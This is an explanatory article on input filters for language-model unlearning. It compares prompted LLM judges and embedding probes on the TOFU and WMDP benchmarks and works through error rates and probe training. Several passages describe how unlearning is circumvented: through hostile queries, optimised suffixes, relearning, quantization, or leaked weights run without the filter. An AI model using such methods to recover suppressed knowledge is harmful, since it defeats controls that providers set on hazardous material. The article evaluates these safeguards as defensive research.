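# Input filters for language-model unlearning: prompted language-model judges and classifiers trained on embeddings

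## What an unlearning filter does and how its errors are counted

Machine unlearning is the task of making a trained model behave as if it had never learned chosen parts of its training data. Privacy law first motivated the field. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, but a company that has already trained a model on such data cannot remove it from the model by deleting a record, because training spreads what the model learns across millions or billions of numerical weights. Copyright disputes and concern about hazardous knowledge have since increased the demand for unlearning. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted material is the obvious remedy, but for a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, it costs far too much to repeat for every request.

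An unlearning filter sorts queries into those the model may answer and those it may not. It is a substitute for changing the model's weights and takes less compute.

An unlearning task has a forget set, which holds the examples or questions the model should no longer be able to answer, and a retain set, which holds those it should answer as before. In their survey of the field, *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) define unlearning as the search for outputs as close as possible to those of a model trained on the retain set alone. Under this definition, the model should reveal as little as possible about the forget set and lose no ability elsewhere.

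### The path of a query

Suppose a company must make its language model forget Carmen Montenegro, a fictional novelist from a test dataset, but still answer questions about Raven Marais, another fictional person from the same dataset. A user asks which genre Montenegro writes in. Before the question reaches the main model, an input filter gives it a score between 0 and 1, say 0.97. The company has set the threshold at 0.5, and the filter treats any query that scores higher as forbidden, so the user gets a refusal or some other substitute for the answer. The next user asks about Marais's career. The filter scores this question 0.02 and passes it to the main model unchanged. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind, in which a small language model trained as a classifier supplies the score.

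Two kinds of component can produce the score. A prompted filter is a language model that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the query concerns any person on a list, without task-specific training. A trained filter is fitted to labelled queries. Many trained filters work on an embedding, a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a piece of text. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results, while the model that produces the embedding stays fixed. The most complex are small language models whose weights are all updated in training.

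An output filter checks the main model's draft answer and withholds it if it contains forbidden material, so it can catch leaks that the question gave no sign of. However, the main model has to write an answer first, and that answer must have some content to check. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, used output filters on questions with full-sentence answers. For multiple-choice questions, they filtered the input instead, because a single-letter answer looks the same whether or not the subject is dangerous.

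A prompt prefix is an instruction attached to all queries without sorting them, for instance to answer as though one had never heard of Harry Potter. When Thaker and colleagues tried that prefix, the accuracy of a small Llama 2 chat model on HellaSwag, a common-sense test unrelated to the books, fell from 0.577 to 0.189. When they tried a one-line prefix on invented authors, the model's responses did not change. An input filter avoids this loss of accuracy on permitted queries, as long as it recognises them as permitted.

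Most of the literature studies fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the recorded answer more probable. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses this adjustment on the forget set. A common variant, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on retain examples to limit the harm to the model. It minimises −*L*(forget set) + *L*(retain set), where *L* is the training loss, which is low when the model reproduces the recorded answers. The harm can still be severe. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested four fine-tuning methods and saw models begin to produce gibberish after only two passes over the data.

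### The three benchmarks

Montenegro and Marais come from TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a dataset of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote them from a list of attributes such as birthplace, genre, awards and the parents' professions. Since the authors exist nowhere else, a researcher who fine-tunes a model on the dataset knows that all its knowledge of them came from there, and can build a model to compare against by fine-tuning a second copy on the retain set alone. The task is to forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors, or 2, 10 or 20 people. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gives the corresponding numbers of questions as 40, 200 or 400 to forget and 3,960, 3,800 or 3,600 to keep. Further questions about real authors and general facts measure the damage to knowledge that is progressively less related to the forgotten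 material.

TOFU's forgotten and kept authors were generated in the same way, so only their identity separates them. A filter can still tell them apart fairly easily, because the instructions to GPT-4 required the author's full name in every question. Thaker and colleagues point out that a plain search for names therefore does very well. A good result on TOFU is weak evidence that a filter will recognize subjects that aren't named in every question.

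WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has no such label. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled expert-written, four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions deliberately cover precursors, neighbouring topics and components instead of the real hazards, on the reasoning that a model that lacks this related knowledge will probably lack the dangerous knowledge too. An early version had 4,157 questions, while *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 3,668. Li and colleagues gave their own unlearning method only related documents, such as research papers, and not the test questions. Under that rule, a method has to recognise WMDP questions it has not been given before, whereas TOFU's forget questions are known in advance.

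MMLU, a collection of roughly 14,000 multiple-choice test questions in 57 academic subjects, tests knowledge the model should keep. A falling score is a sign that unlearning has affected more than its target. The most informative subjects are those closest to WMDP, namely college biology, virology, college computer science and computer security.

WMDP and MMLU questions each have four options, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent. A model that has forgotten the hazardous material should therefore get about that score on WMDP. A score of zero would suggest that the model still retains the material, because consistently avoiding the right answer requires identifying it.

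An average over MMLU's 57 subjects can conceal a large loss in one of them. In Thaker and colleagues' comparison, RMU, the fine-tuning method associated with WMDP, lowers accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, most of the way to chance, while overall MMLU accuracy falls only from 58.1 to 57.1. But accuracy on MMLU's virology questions falls from 52.4 to 25.9, so the model has lost ordinary virology along with the hazardous kind. A filter that blocked every virology question could also leave the average almost unchanged.

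### Two error rates and a base rate

A filter can fail in two ways. Under-filtering means letting forbidden queries through, and the false negative rate measures it as the fraction of forbidden queries that pass. Over-filtering means blocking permitted queries, and the false positive rate measures it as the fraction of permitted queries that the filter blocks. Because the two rates have different denominators, even a low false positive rate can mean that most blocked queries were permitted ones when forbidden queries are rare.

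Suppose a filter with a false negative rate of 5 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent receives 10,000 queries, of which 100 are forbidden.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden queries | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Permitted queries | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All queries | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

Of the 194 flags, 99 are on harmless queries, so about half of the flags are mistakes even though both error rates look low. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because this filter gets 98.96 per cent of the queries right and a filter that never blocked anything would get 99 per cent.

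In general, if *π* is the share of forbidden queries in the traffic, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

(1 − *π*) × FPR ÷ [(1 − *π*) × FPR + *π* × (1 − FNR)].

With the same two error rates, the share of flags that are wrong is about 9 per cent when one query in ten is forbidden, as in TOFU's largest split, and 91 per cent when one query in a thousand is forbidden. A benchmark with many forbidden questions therefore makes a filter's flags look much more reliable than they would be in a service where such questions are rare. For only a tenth of the flags to be wrong in the worked example, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

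Papers do not always report these two rates. For TOFU, Thaker and colleagues report the fraction of forget questions that were refused, which is one minus the false negative rate. For retain questions, they report the fraction answered correctly, so any mistakes by the main model lower that figure too.

Multiple-choice scores can also obscure a filter's misses. Suppose a model scores 63.7 per cent on a set of forbidden questions, and a filter catches half of them and replaces the answers with random picks. If the filter's misses are unrelated to which questions the model answers correctly, the combined score will be about 44 per cent. This looks like substantial forgetting, but half of the forbidden questions still reach the unchanged model.

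### Whether filtering counts as unlearning

Filtering does not meet the strict definition of unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, reserves the term "exact unlearning" for methods that guarantee a model statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set, whereas a filter leaves the original model unchanged. Thaker and colleagues concede this, and also that their filters would fail TOFU's statistical test, which compares the answer probabilities of the unlearned model with those of the retrained one.

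Their case for filters assumes that users can only send queries to the model and read its answers, as customers of a commercial service do. Such users never touch the weights and have no retrained model to compare against, so only the output can harm or protect anyone, and a filter can change the output as well as fine-tuning can. Their second argument is that if a company published the weights before the deletion request arrived, copies are already in circulation and no later change to the model can recall them. They conclude that, for privacy, unlearning only makes sense where the weights have stayed private, and in that case only the output matters. Liu and colleagues make a similar assumption and call their aim "weak unlearning", meaning a match in outputs rather than in weights.

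Besides their assumption about the interface, Thaker and colleagues assume that users are "honest but curious", meaning that they ask straightforward questions about forgotten topics and do not craft inputs to defeat the filter. Deployed services cannot guarantee that users will behave this way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) similarly objects that hostile queries may still extract the knowledge because the model is unchanged.

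A second objection is that a filter does not change the model's weights. If the weights leak or the company publishes them, the recipient gets the model without the filter and with all the knowledge the filter was meant to block.

The third is about proof. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, ask what evidence a provider could produce that it had honoured a deletion request. Their test takes a recorded answer, computes how much less probable each token is under the unlearned model than under the original, and averages the differences. If these averages are clearly larger for the forgotten examples than for the kept ones, the provider has evidence of deletion. A filter leaves the model unchanged, so every difference is zero. Tiwary and colleagues therefore say that filters and other methods that act only while the model is running offer "no parameter-level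 evidence of deletion".

This is a sound point against filters, but it supports fine-tuning less than it seems to. The paper opens by comparing eleven methods that change a model's weights, and three of them, including plain gradient ascent, failed the same audit. A wide gap shows that the recorded answer has become less probable, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The system that Tiwary and colleagues propose also ends in an output filter, since the original model drafts the answers and the unlearned copy detects and rejects forbidden ones. The system depends on the weights staying confidential, and they warn that using it on openly released models would carry severe privacy risks.

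Thaker and colleagues answered the objection about weights by saying that nobody had conclusively shown fine-tuning to be more robust than a filter. This was debatable in 2024. Li and colleagues reported that linear probes could extract almost none of the hazardous knowledge from their unlearned models. They also reported that an automated attack that broke the original model in under 50 steps got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. But the attack experiment used only one question from each of two subjects.

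Later evidence mostly points the other way. Ren and colleagues survey experiments on gradient ascent and related methods, which aim most directly at removing knowledge. In one experiment, attackers who appended optimised strings of characters to their questions recovered 54 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. In another, part of a question about forgotten material brought back an answer that the full question no longer produced. Further training on related but harmless data also restored forgotten material. The most powerful attacks directly alter the numbers that represent the input. One study in the survey found that these attacks can make a model produce facts it never learned, so their success does not prove that the knowledge was still there.

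The survey also covers work on what happens inside such models. A model that had forgotten an author should treat questions about that author like questions about authors it was never trained on. After unlearning on TOFU, however, the internal representations of forgotten authors had moved far from those of both kept and never-seen authors, which remained close together. When the researchers put a forgotten question next to a permitted one, the model's answers to the permitted one also got worse. Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent teaches the model to detect the forbidden subject and respond as though it lacked the knowledge. If they are right, this sort of fine-tuning builds a filter into the weights, where nobody can set its threshold or read its error rates directly.

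*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) finds that even when users are not hostile and can only send ordinary questions, fine-tuned models struggle to withhold the knowledge if the same question arrives in a different format. Criticism of fine-tuning continued in 2026. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Kupssinskü (2026) describes unlearning through weight changes as expensive, hard to audit and reversible by quantization, the routine practice of storing weights at lower precision to save memory. Kupssinskü is promoting a rival method and so has a reason to be severe, but Tiwary and colleagues, whose own method starts from fine-tuned models, also write that standard fine-tuning often achieves only superficial suppression.

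So the 2024 reply has held up as a criticism of fine-tuning, but a filter is still not safe once someone obtains the model's weights. They can run the model without the filter and ask for the forgotten material, whereas recovering it from a fine-tuned model takes an attack or retraining that may not succeed.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of unlearning. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, while suppression may be enough to control harmful knowledge. Keeping the model intact can even help with the second purpose. Li and colleagues recommend serving an unlearned model to the public and the unrestricted one to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. A provider that unlearns by fine-tuning has to maintain two models to do this, but one that uses a filter can run a single model and switch the filter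 off for approved users.

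## Filters made by prompting a language model

To build a prompted filter, a developer writes a prompt that describes the forbidden subject and has a slot for the user's text. A program fills the slot and sends the prompt to a language model, the judge, which replies yes or no. Based on the answer, the program refuses the query or passes it on.

For TOFU, the description can be a list of the invented authors' names, and the judge should output "yes" when the query concerns anyone on the list.

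The program also needs a rule for replies that are neither yes nor no. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) searches the reply for either word and counts anything else as a no, so a garbled reply lets the query through. A provider worried about hazardous knowledge might prefer to count such replies as a yes.

When the judge answers with one word, the developer has no threshold to adjust. If the filter is too strict or too lenient, they have to reword the prompt or change the judge.

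Any language model can serve as the judge, including the main model itself. Thaker and colleagues caution against using a hosted judge such as GPT-4 when the text is private. For example, a hospital that had fine-tuned a model on patient records would have to send text about its patients to an outside company for checking.

### How the wording draws the line

A list of names leaves little room for interpretation, but there is no such list for hazardous knowledge. The developer must instead find a question for the judge that separates hazardous knowledge from ordinary science. For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues asked the judge, "Would the following be appropriate for a general college biology or computer science exam?" If the judge answered no, they took the user's question to be too specialised and decided it should be blocked.

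On its own, this wording would block most ordinary queries, because a question about the French Revolution doesn't suit a biology exam either. They therefore first ask whether the text contains "topics such as biology and computer science". The filter blocks a query only if the answer to this question is yes and the answer to the exam question is no. A query about the French Revolution passes because it gets a no to the topic question. One about photosynthesis passes because it gets two yeses. One about modifying a virus to carry a foreign gene should get a yes and then a no, and so be blocked.

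Neither question mentions weapons, harm or chemistry, although chemistry is one of WMDP's three subjects. This filter separates expert questions from non-expert ones, which distinguishes dangerous questions from harmless ones only to the extent that dangerous questions are also advanced.

### Forgetting invented authors

On TOFU, Thaker and colleagues filtered outputs by prompting a language model to judge whether the main model's draft answer contained information about any of the listed people. Judging the answers is probably about as easy as judging the questions, since most of the benchmark's paraphrased answers name the author too.

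The main model was a copy of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on all 200 authors. The two judges were GPT-4 and a Llama 2 model of the same size without the TOFU training. A plain text search for the names served as a comparison. In the table, "forget" is the share of forget questions the system refused, and "retain" is the share of retain questions for which it gave the recorded answer.

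| Authors to forget | GPT-4, forget | GPT-4, retain | Llama 2, forget | Llama 2, retain | Name search, forget | Name search, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1%) | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.825 | 0.753 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 (5%) | 0.975 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.099 | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| 20 (10%) | 0.922 | 0.995 | 0.925 | 0.212 | 0.92 | 1.0 |

With ten authors to forget, the Llama 2 judge has a better forget score than GPT-4, but only because it blocked nearly everything. Both judges were used with the same main model, which gave the recorded answer to 99.6 per cent of the retain questions with GPT-4 as the judge but only 9.9 per cent with Llama 2. The model could therefore answer almost all of them, and the drop must come from the filter. The Llama 2 judge blocked about 3,400 of the 3,800 retain questions and 199 of the 200 forget questions, so roughly 94 per cent of its flags were wrong.

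A filter that blocked everything would get a perfect forget score of 1.0, so the forget score is of little use without the retain score. Comparing how often the judge blocks forbidden and permitted answers is more informative. With two names on the list, Llama 2 blocked 82.5 per cent of forbidden answers and about 25 per cent of permitted ones. With ten names, it blocked 99.5 per cent and about 90 per cent, so whether it blocked an answer hardly depended on whom the answer was about.

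GPT-4 made few errors of either kind, but the text search did about as well. The search caught more than GPT-4 with two names, less with ten and the same with twenty, and it never blocked a permitted answer. Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers build in enough dependence between examples to make them harder to sort this way. Some researchers later stopped running a filter on TOFU at all. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses filtering as a baseline but assumes a perfect classifier that rejects any query containing a forgotten author's name.

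### Forgetting hazardous knowledge

On WMDP, the small Llama 2 model was again the judge, and it checked the questions. When it flagged one, the program added the instruction "Give a random incorrect answer" and sent the question to the main model.

The filter did little harm to permitted knowledge. Overall MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1 to 56.6 per cent. Virology accuracy, which RMU had halved, fell only from 52.4 to 48.2 per cent. Accuracy in college computer science rose from 50 to 54 per cent, but this is presumably noise, so changes of a few points in a single subject are weak evidence of the filter's effect.

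However, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell only from 63.7 to 47.5 per cent, far short of the 25 per cent that guessing would give. Thaker and colleagues do not report how many questions the judge flagged, but the accuracy figures allow an estimate. Let *a* be the accuracy without the filter, *b* the accuracy with it, *c* the accuracy on flagged questions and *f* the share of questions flagged. If the flags are unrelated to which questions the main model can answer, then

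*b* = (1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* × *c*, so *f* = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *c*).

If the main model answered flagged questions at chance, *c* is 25 and *f* is 16.2 ÷ 38.7, or about 42 per cent. If it followed the instruction perfectly and always answered wrongly, *c* is 0 and *f* is 16.2 ÷ 63.7, or about 25 per cent. The same calculation gives an *f* of 15 to 35 per cent for cybersecurity, 23 to 50 per cent for chemistry and 3 to 5 per cent for MMLU.

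The true shares could be higher, because the main model may sometimes have ignored the instruction and answered correctly. The judge was also looking for expert questions, which the main model probably got wrong more often anyway, so flagging them would lower the score less. Even so, more than half of the biology questions probably reached the main model unchanged. Thaker and colleagues write that their filter captures what separates WMDP from MMLU and so performs very strongly, which is fair for the retain side but overstates how well the filter works on the forget side.

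MMLU scores may also understate how much the filter would reduce the main model's performance in ordinary use. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten, the filter lowered the model's score from 7.33 to 6.48. One possible reason is that a request for programming help involves computer science but does not look like an exam question.

The same small judge blocked too much on TOFU and too little on WMDP. One simple explanation is that it tends to answer yes, which blocks the answer on TOFU but, in reply to the exam question on WMDP, lets the query through. Thaker and colleagues did not test this, though they could have by rewording each question so that the opposite reply led to a block.

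### Why prompted judges make mistakes

The Llama 2 judge's failure on TOFU looks like weak instruction following. Its prompt contained every name, and it needed no other information about the authors. GPT-4 did well with the same prompt. A linear classifier that Thaker and colleagues trained on the Llama 2 model's internal representations also did well, so those representations must have contained the necessary information.

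Newer small judges have the opposite problem and block too little. Cai, Shabihi and colleagues repeated the TOFU test with several open models in *AegisLLM* (April 2025). Qwen2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba with 72 billion weights, blocked between 97.5 and 100 per cent of the forbidden material. Llama 3 8B, the successor to the small Llama 2, blocked only 65, 51 and 62 per cent for the three forget sets. Llama 2 doesn't always say yes either. When Pan and Wang had a chat version of the same size judge questions instead of answers, it blocked only about a fifth of the forget questions. Small judges seem to be sensitive to details of the set-up, and a developer can't predict from a model's name whether it will block too much or too little.

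Weak judges do worse with long lists of names. Llama 2's retain score fell sharply between two names and ten, while GPT-4's barely changed. But Llama 2 did slightly better with twenty names than with ten, and Llama 3 8B also had its worst result with ten. Thaker and colleagues suggest that which names are on the list may matter, as well as how many. They also expect such filters to become less effective and slower as the list grows, and twenty names is a short list for a service that receives deletion requests from the public.

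A stronger judge doesn't help if the prompt asks the wrong question. Pan and Wang reran the two WMDP prompts word for word on newer judges and counted the refusals directly. Llama 3 8B flagged 39.5 per cent of the biology questions, 63.7 per cent of cybersecurity and 32.8 per cent of chemistry. Qwen3-14B, a newer and larger model, flagged 47.0, 59.6 and 75.7 per cent. But it also flagged 28.4 per cent of MMLU, about twice Llama 3 8B's 14.5 per cent.

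These judges both missed forbidden questions and blocked permitted ones, so making the filter stricter or more lenient would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. If one query in ten were a forbidden biology question and the rest resembled MMLU, about 84 per cent of Qwen3-14B's flags would be wrong. Both errors probably arise because the prompt asks the judge whether a question belongs in an exam. MMLU includes medicine, and a question about treating a patient contains biology but belongs in a medical exam rather than a general biology one. A judge that reads the prompt literally should answer that the question contains biology but doesn't belong in the exam, and the filter then blocks a harmless question. Similarly, a WMDP question about a well-known technique may suit a college exam, in which case the filter lets a forbidden question through.

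The judge may also lack necessary knowledge. If an answer about Montenegro mentions only her birthplace and the title of a book, a judge that has only her name cannot tell that the answer is about her. The text search missed 6 to 8 per cent of the forbidden answers in the larger forget sets, presumably because those answers lacked a full name. GPT-4 did better than the search with ten authors but not with twenty. Thaker and colleagues say GPT-4's success is perhaps unsurprising because it wrote the dataset, but this seems a weak explanation when a text search with no knowledge did as well. Missing knowledge could matter much more for hazardous subjects, since a judge may need to know a fair amount of virology to see what a technical question is for. None of these experiments isolates the effect of missing knowledge.

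A developer can identify the problem by changing one thing at a time. If a larger judge fixes the errors, the small one could not follow the prompt or lacked the knowledge. If a shorter list fixes them, the original list was too long. If both errors persist with a strong judge, the question needs rewriting.

### Letting software improve the prompt

AegisLLM replaces the exam question with a description of the forbidden category and then adjusts the prompt automatically. Its input filter, which Cai and colleagues call the Orchestrator, checks each query first. If the query passes, the main model answers it, and another prompted judge checks the answer and can send the query back to the Orchestrator. The system responds to blocked open-ended queries with a fixed refusal. For blocked multiple-choice questions, a program picks an option at random, so the system does not rely on the main model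 following an instruction to answer wrongly.

The Orchestrator's prompt contains a list of topics, and the judge must decide whether the query attempts to probe knowledge about them. It writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. For WMDP, Cai and colleagues took the topics from a diagram in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Some are specific, such as dual-use virology, viral vector research and getting past detection. Others are very broad, including "General Knowledge" under chemistry and "Background Knowledge" under cybersecurity.

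Cai and colleagues then optimised the prompt with DSPy, an open-source toolkit, without changing the judge's weights. DSPy proposes new instructions or a new selection of solved examples, tests the revised prompt on labelled questions, and uses the scores to choose what to try next. They used 50 WMDP questions labelled as related and 50 MMLU questions labelled as unrelated, and the process took fewer than 300 calls to a model. Of these questions, 20 were for training and 80 for validation. All 100 needed labels, although they advertise the method as needing only 20 training examples.

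The table gives the percentage of questions that the system flagged before and after this process, with WMDP averaged over its three subjects.

| Judge | WMDP, before | WMDP, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 97.9 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Llama 8B | 85.5 | 93.5 | 12.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.7 | 95.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 68.1 | 89.6 | 3.7 | 4.9 |

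With Llama 3 8B as both judge and main model, accuracy on WMDP fell almost to chance, from 70.8 to 25.4 per cent in biology, from 47.2 to 24.4 in cybersecurity and from 51.0 to 27.2 in chemistry. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.1 to 58.4. Random answers to 8.3 per cent of MMLU would lower accuracy by only about three points, so some of this loss probably has another cause, such as how the system puts questions to the main model.

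These results are much better than those of the exam question, but the comparison is not very precise. When Cai and colleagues ran the older filter on Llama 3 8B, it left biology accuracy at 61.2 per cent. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) reproduces what appears to be an earlier write-up of the same project, in which the older filter left biology accuracy at 51.4 per cent from almost the same starting point. The older filter's MT-Bench score was 1.93 in the earlier write-up and 6.14 in the later one. Differences this large suggest that small implementation choices matter a great deal, and a developer should not rely on either set of figures.

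The comparison with fine-tuning is also uneven, because AegisLLM's optimiser worked with 50 of WMDP's questions and RMU with none.

Before prompt optimisation, GPT-4o flagged fewer WMDP questions than Llama 3 8B did, and only 49 per cent of those on cybersecurity. This is the most surprising result in the table, because GPT-4o surely understood the questions better than the smaller model. The likely reason is that many WMDP questions are not dangerous in themselves. The benchmark was designed to test knowledge close to the dangerous kind, and a capable judge may reasonably let such questions pass on their merits. After optimisation, GPT-4o flagged 81 per cent of the cybersecurity questions. Its knowledge had not changed, so the new prompt must have given it a better idea of what counts as dangerous under the benchmark.

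The solved examples in one of the optimised prompts show how arbitrary the line between blocked and allowed questions can look. The questions to block include two about defence, one on a memory protection that makes software harder to exploit and one on stopping attackers who take over a program's execution. The questions to allow include one about how a phishing attack could reach the owner of a smart home device and one about what biologists learned from the adenovirus. Nobody could infer these labels from the words "hazardous knowledge", so the judge has to learn from examples what a WMDP question looks like. This may be of limited use to a provider whose users don't ask questions like WMDP's.

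The prompt can also introduce over-filtering in the same way. Another of its examples is a textbook-style question about cloning frogs, marked to be blocked on the grounds that manipulating genetic material might have implications for bioweapons.

Cai and colleagues count a doubtful case as a success. A user asks for ways to visualise the stages of a cybersecurity incident. The Orchestrator passes the question as harmless, and the main model describes a standard framework called the Cyber Kill Chain. The second judge then flags the answer because it lays out the stages of an attack, and the system refuses. A provider might want this refusal from a model that should know nothing about cyberattacks, but it would block an ordinary question from a security trainer.

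On TOFU, Cai and colleagues used the topic prompt with the authors' names and did not optimise it. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, the system refused between 95 and 98.5 per cent of forget questions, compared with 51 to 65 per cent for the older filter. They give no retain figures for TOFU. The improvement may be real, but it can't be established from refusals of forget questions alone, because the Llama 2 judge also reached 99.5 per cent by blocking almost everything.

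The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, which is trained to reason at length, scored 85 to 89 per cent on TOFU, worse than the ordinary Llama of the same size. Cai and colleagues suspect that reasoning models work poorly with solved examples in the prompt. That cannot explain the TOFU result, because the unoptimised prompt had no solved examples. On WMDP, the same model improved once the prompt included them.

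### One judge, four prompts

Both research groups used Llama 3 8B as the judge, so their results show how much the prompt's wording matters. Pan and Wang also tried another kind of prompt, for which a language model first reads groups of forget questions and writes a short rule for each group. One rule describes requests for detailed instructions for making hazardous chemical or biological agents. The judge then decides whether a query matches any of the three rules nearest to it. Their complete system first uses an embedding to screen out unrelated queries, but the last row gives the results without that step.

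| Prompt for Llama 3 8B | Biology flagged | Cybersecurity flagged | Chemistry flagged | MMLU flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question, run by Pan and Wang | 39.5% | 63.7% | 32.8% | 14.5% |
| AegisLLM's topic list | 87.6% | 67.1% | 67.4% | 5.4% |
| AegisLLM's optimised prompt | 99.1% | 97.4% | 97.3% | 8.3% |
| Rules written from forget questions | 97.8% | 98.6% | 93.9% | 27.4% |

The MMLU figures may not be directly comparable, because the two groups may have used different selections of questions and AegisLLM's second judge may have contributed some of its flags. Even so, the differences between rows are larger than most differences between judges. A prompt that named the topics caught more than twice as many biology questions as one that asked about exams, and it blocked less of MMLU. A developer with a small judge and a poor prompt would therefore probably do better to rewrite the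 prompt before trying a larger model. The best models of 2026 are much stronger than any judge in these experiments and may make fewer mistakes in applying a description, but they would still have to guess at any boundary the description leaves out.

The rules written from forget questions caught nearly everything but blocked more than a quarter of MMLU. One possible reason is that the model that wrote them was given only forbidden questions, with no examples of what to allow. This can't be the whole explanation, since AegisLLM's plain topic list had no examples either and blocked far less. Checking each query against three loosely worded rules may also contribute, because it gives the judge three chances to find a match.

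## Filters trained on embeddings

A prompted judge requires a written description of the forbidden subject's boundary. A developer who cannot write one, but can label example queries as forbidden or permitted, can train a classifier to learn the boundary from those examples. The classifier can be very small if it takes an embedding as input.

### From a query to a decision

A language model splits the query into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer revises a token's numbers based on other tokens, so "cell" gets different numbers in a question about biology than in one about prisons. A token's numbers after a given layer are its hidden state. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

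A query of 30 tokens produces 30 hidden states at each layer, but the classifier takes a single list of numbers of fixed length. Pooling reduces the hidden states to one such list, the query's embedding *z*. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's hidden state, which is the only one that can reflect the whole query because Llama models process text from left to right. Mean pooling averages all the hidden states, number by number.

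A linear probe turns *z* into a score:

*p* = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in *z*, and *w* · *z* is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The constant *b* shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function σ converts the total into a score *p* between 0 and 1, and a total of zero becomes 0.5. The filter blocks the query if *p* is above the threshold.

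For example, suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and let *w* = (2, −1), *b* = −1 and the threshold be 0.5.

| Query | *z* | *w* · *z* + *b* | *p* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: how to modify a dangerous virus | (1.2, 0.3) | 1.1 | 0.75 | Block |
| Permitted: a textbook question on virology | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.60 | Block |
| Permitted: the French Revolution | (0.1, 0.8) | −1.6 | 0.17 | Pass |

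The textbook question shares much of its vocabulary and subject with the forbidden one, so their embeddings are close together. The probe only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, so similar embeddings get similar scores. Over-filtering therefore mainly affects questions on closely related subjects, and the question about the French Revolution is not at risk of being blocked.

A threshold of 0.7 would give the right decision for all three queries, but it would also let through any forbidden query that scored 0.6. The probe blocks every query on one side of a straight line. At a threshold of 0.5, it blocks queries for which 2*z*₁ − *z*₂ is more than 1, and at 0.7, more than about 1.85. Changing the threshold shifts the line but doesn't change its slope, so the developer has to change the weights to do that.

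### Training the weights

Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For an example with label *c*, which is 1 if the query is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted, the loss is

*L* = −[*c* × ln *p* + (1 − *c*) × ln(1 − *p*)].

The three queries above have losses of 0.29, 0.91 and 0.18. The textbook question has the largest loss because the probe misclassified it. The loss is much larger for a confident mistake. For example, a permitted query with a score of 0.99 would have a loss of 4.6.

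To reduce the loss, the training program sums (*p* − *c*) × *z* and (*p* − *c*) over the examples, then subtracts a multiple of the first sum from *w* and the same multiple of the second from *b*. With a multiple of 1, one step on these three queries changes *w* to about (1.74, −1.30) and *b* to −1.52. The scores become 0.55, 0.39 and 0.08, so the textbook question now passes and the forbidden one is still blocked, but by a smaller margin. If the training data had not included the textbook question, one step with the same multiple would have raised its score from 0.60 to 0.67.

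Training a linear probe changes only *w* and *b*, while the language model that supplies *z* stays frozen. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same score and loss, and adds a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

### Which tokens and which layer

Averaging can dilute a short forbidden passage. Suppose a query has ten tokens, one at (3, 0) and nine at (0.1, 0.8). Their average is (0.39, 0.72), which scores 0.28 with the original weights from the worked example, so the query passes. If the filter instead scores each token separately and keeps the highest score, the query gets 0.99. But a single stray token can then block a harmless query.

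Researchers use "max pooling" to mean either keeping the highest token score or taking the largest value in each hidden-state dimension across the tokens before scoring. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several compromises, including taking the highest average over any short run of tokens and using an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes mean pooling as scoring every token and averaging the scores. For a linear probe, this gives the same result as averaging the hidden states first, as long as the scores are averaged before the sigmoid.

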